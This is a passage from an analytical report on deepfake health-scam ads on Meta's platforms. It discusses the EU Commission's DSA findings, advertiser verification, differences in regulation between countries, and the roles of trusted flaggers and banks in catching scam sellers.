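On 3 December 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had breached the DSA by failing to protect people from scam ads. It said that millions of these ads had generated billions of impressions in the EU. According to the findings, Meta had not properly assessed the risk, lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in large numbers, often automatically, and had not given users adequate tools for reporting the ads.

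The Commission's findings do not compare languages. Its evidence included complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian authorities, but this doesn't show that users in those countries had the worst protection. Ireland's regulator has a special role because Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin.

Most of the Commission's proposed measures would not require anyone to understand the ads. They include identifying who is behind ads, exchanging warnings with banks and other trusted organisations, and making it easy to report many suspected scams at once. The Commission also wants Meta to give its human reviewers adequate training and resources. This proposal is the most likely to help small languages in particular, if Meta spends some of the money on people who know the local doctors and presenters.

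Meta rejects the findings and says it removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The ad total does not show how many scam ads Meta missed. If it was 90 per cent of all scam ads, about 18 million got through, and if it was half, 159 million did.

Meta can now respond before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be more than $12 billion on 2025 revenue.

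### Checking who pays for an ad

To pass advertiser verification, an individual might submit an identity document and a live selfie, while a company might submit its registration number and proof that the applicant may act for it. The platform can then compare these details with the name on the payment card and show the advertiser's name to users. These checks don't require the platform to recognise a Slovenian surgeon or understand what he says.

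Verification mainly helps by making bans harder to evade. The platform can close every page linked to the same identity, and the scammer then needs a new identity to start again, whereas an unverified scammer can replace a disabled page in minutes. Verification does not stop a criminal from using a stolen passport, a hacked business account or a company registered in someone else's name.

Suppose a scammer has 20 identities and submits up to 1,000 ads. Without verification, the platform blocks each scam ad it detects, but the scammer carries on from new pages. With verification, the platform permanently bans an identity the first time it catches one of its ads. If the platform catches a share *r* of scam ads, the scammer publishes an average of (1 − r) ÷ r ads per identity before the ban.

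| Recall | Ads published without verification | Ads published with verification |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 5 |
| 40% | 600 | 30 |
| 5% | 950 | 380 |

If the first row represents English and the second a smaller language, verification cuts the difference between them from 400 scam ads to 25. The smaller language gets far fewer scams than before, but it now gets six times as many as English, up from three times as many. Verification helps much less in a language where the platform catches hardly any scams, because the platform has to identify one scam before it can ban anyone.

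Verification could also let detection in one language protect users of another. If the same scammer submits an English ad and a batch of Slovene ones, the platform has an 80 per cent chance of catching the English ad, and the ban would then cover the Slovene ads too. A careful scammer would therefore use a separate identity for each country.

Meta already verifies some advertisers. Its spokesperson Thomas Richards listed verification among the company's defences in his reply to the Commission, according to the Oman Observer's *Meta ordered to protect users From AI scams on Instagram, Facebook* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. How well verification protects users depends on which advertisers Meta exempts. If Meta asks for documents only when software flags an ad as risky, a Hungarian scam that the software misses also escapes verification. Checking every advertiser would prevent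 this, but it would delay small businesses that want to advertise a sale the next day.

### Does protection follow regulation?

Reuters reported in November 2025 on internal documents describing how Meta weighed the cost of fighting scams. In one document, Meta projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95 per cent certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. If they were less certain but still suspected fraud, Meta charged the advertiser higher prices to discourage it.

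As with speech detectors, a single threshold could work less well in some languages than in others. If the software rated a scam 97 per cent likely to be fraudulent in English but only 80 per cent likely in Slovene, the English advertiser would lose the account, while the Slovene one would pay more and keep advertising.

According to Reuters, the documents also show that Meta planned to concentrate on countries where it expected regulators to act soon. The company expected fines of up to $1 billion, but was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with a higher legal risk, such as those falsely claiming to represent a public figure. On those figures, the largest expected fine would have cost less than two months of that revenue. A fine of 6 per cent of turnover under the DSA would be much larger relative to that revenue.

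Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach and the 10 per cent estimate was rough and included too much. He also disputed that Meta acts only when regulators are about to act, and said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent worldwide in 18 months. As with Meta's figures on celeb-bait, a worldwide fall could hide a rise in some countries.

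Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law in 2024 that requires platforms to verify advertisers and disclose who they are. In December 2025 Reuters reported, again citing internal documents, that scam ads there fell steeply after Meta began verification. But when Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, its system showed their ads more often to people in other countries. If this happens generally, a strict rule in one country exposes people in less regulated neighbouring countries to more scam ads, whatever languages are spoken there.

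This displacement also makes the rule's effect harder to measure. Suppose scam ads fall from 1,000 to 200 a month in a country with a new rule and rise from 1,000 to 1,200 in a similar country without one. A researcher who uses the second country as a control would estimate that the rule prevented 1,000 ads a month, the gap between the two countries after the change. The actual reduction is 800 in the first country and 600 across both.

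Advertiser verification has not stopped scammers from faking doctors in Taiwan. Chen describes scammers making new AI versions of Da-Wen Lu in March 2026. Some of the videos may have been ordinary posts, which advertiser verification does not cover, or may have run on other companies' platforms. Liu Yueh-Ping, who directs the health ministry's Department of Medical Affairs, said that "traditional enforcement alone is no longer sufficient". The ministry is considering further measures, including rules on identifying doctors who appear in online medical content and better ways to report and remove health misinformation.

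In September 2025, Singapore's police used the Online Criminal Harms Act to order Meta to introduce measures such as face recognition against the impersonation of government office holders on Facebook. Meta faced a fine of up to S$1 million if it failed to comply. A government that gives such an order also decides whose faces to protect first, and it may put ministers before doctors. One could test whether the order worked by comparing scams that impersonate the protected officials with scams that impersonate Singaporean doctors, before and after it was issued.

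SmarterArticles reports that in October 2026 the Delhi High Court permanently barred social media accounts from using the heart surgeon Devi Shetty's name, face and voice to promote fake cures. An earlier order had required Meta and Google to remove the videos and disclose details of the accounts behind them. Court orders can work for a surgeon who can afford lawyers, but few people whom scammers impersonate can go to court over each new campaign.

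These cases make regulation a plausible explanation for some differences between markets. They don't show that it matters more than language, because neither Taiwan nor Singapore is a small-language market. Taiwan shares written Chinese with much larger markets, and Singapore uses English. Regulation also can't explain all the differences within the EU, where Hungary and Germany are both subject to the DSA but have very different exposure to health scams. Sometimes regulation delays protection, as it did when Meta held back face matching in Britain and the EU.

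A better test would follow a small-language country as it introduces compulsory verification. If recall there is low because software handles the language badly, verification should reduce the number of scams but leave recall unchanged. If recall is low because Meta puts little effort into countries without strict rules, it should also rise once the rules take effect.

### Banks, trusted flaggers and hospital phone lines

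Local organisations often learn of a scam before the platform does. After scammers faked an interview with the diabetes specialist Jonathan Shaw, his institute in Melbourne received dozens of calls, and many of his patients had seen the video, according to SmarterArticles. The calls were in effect reports from people who knew his name, but they couldn't help stop the ad unless someone passed the information on to the platform.

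Under the DSA, national authorities can designate expert organisations as trusted flaggers, and platforms must give their reports priority. A hospital association or consumer group with that status could collect suspected fakes from every hospital in the country, check them with the doctors and send Meta a single list. In a country of 2 million people, one organisation might cover nearly every doctor scammers are likely to impersonate. Meta says its DSA reports include data on removals prompted by trusted flaggers, so an investigator can check whether anyone in a given country is using the system.

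User reports would be more useful if they included more than the video. Wei-Ming Chen, who runs Taipei Veterans General Hospital, asks people who have been deceived to keep receipts, screenshots and other evidence for investigators. The hospital's operators already tell callers that its doctors do not sell medicine online. They could also ask for the page's name and the shop's address, which a platform could use to find other ads leading to the same seller. The surgeon Jin-Shing Chen says that whenever one video is taken down, another appears, so removing the seller's other ads matters more than removing the one a patient saw.

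Banks can identify fraudulent sellers without seeing their ads. Beth Holland, an American with a painful disorder of the fatty tissue, paid $300 for a cream after seeing a deepfake of her own doctor on Facebook. The cream did nothing, and her card company refunded the money as fraud, SmarterArticles reports. If 20 customers dispute payments to the same shop, a bank has good evidence against it, whatever language the ad was in. The bank could send the shop's details to Meta, which could block every ad that links to it.

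This signal comes late, because customers have to pay, receive the product and realise that it doesn't work before they complain. Banks can act sooner if they recognise a suspicious seller when the payment goes through, as some did for Perumal's patients in New Zealand. A scammer who changes shops every few weeks may still avoid both. A small country's banks will also see fewer disputes about each seller. If a bank needs 20 complaints before it acts, a scam that produces 500 across Europe but only five in Slovenia will never reach the threshold there unless Slovenian banks pool their data with banks elsewhere.
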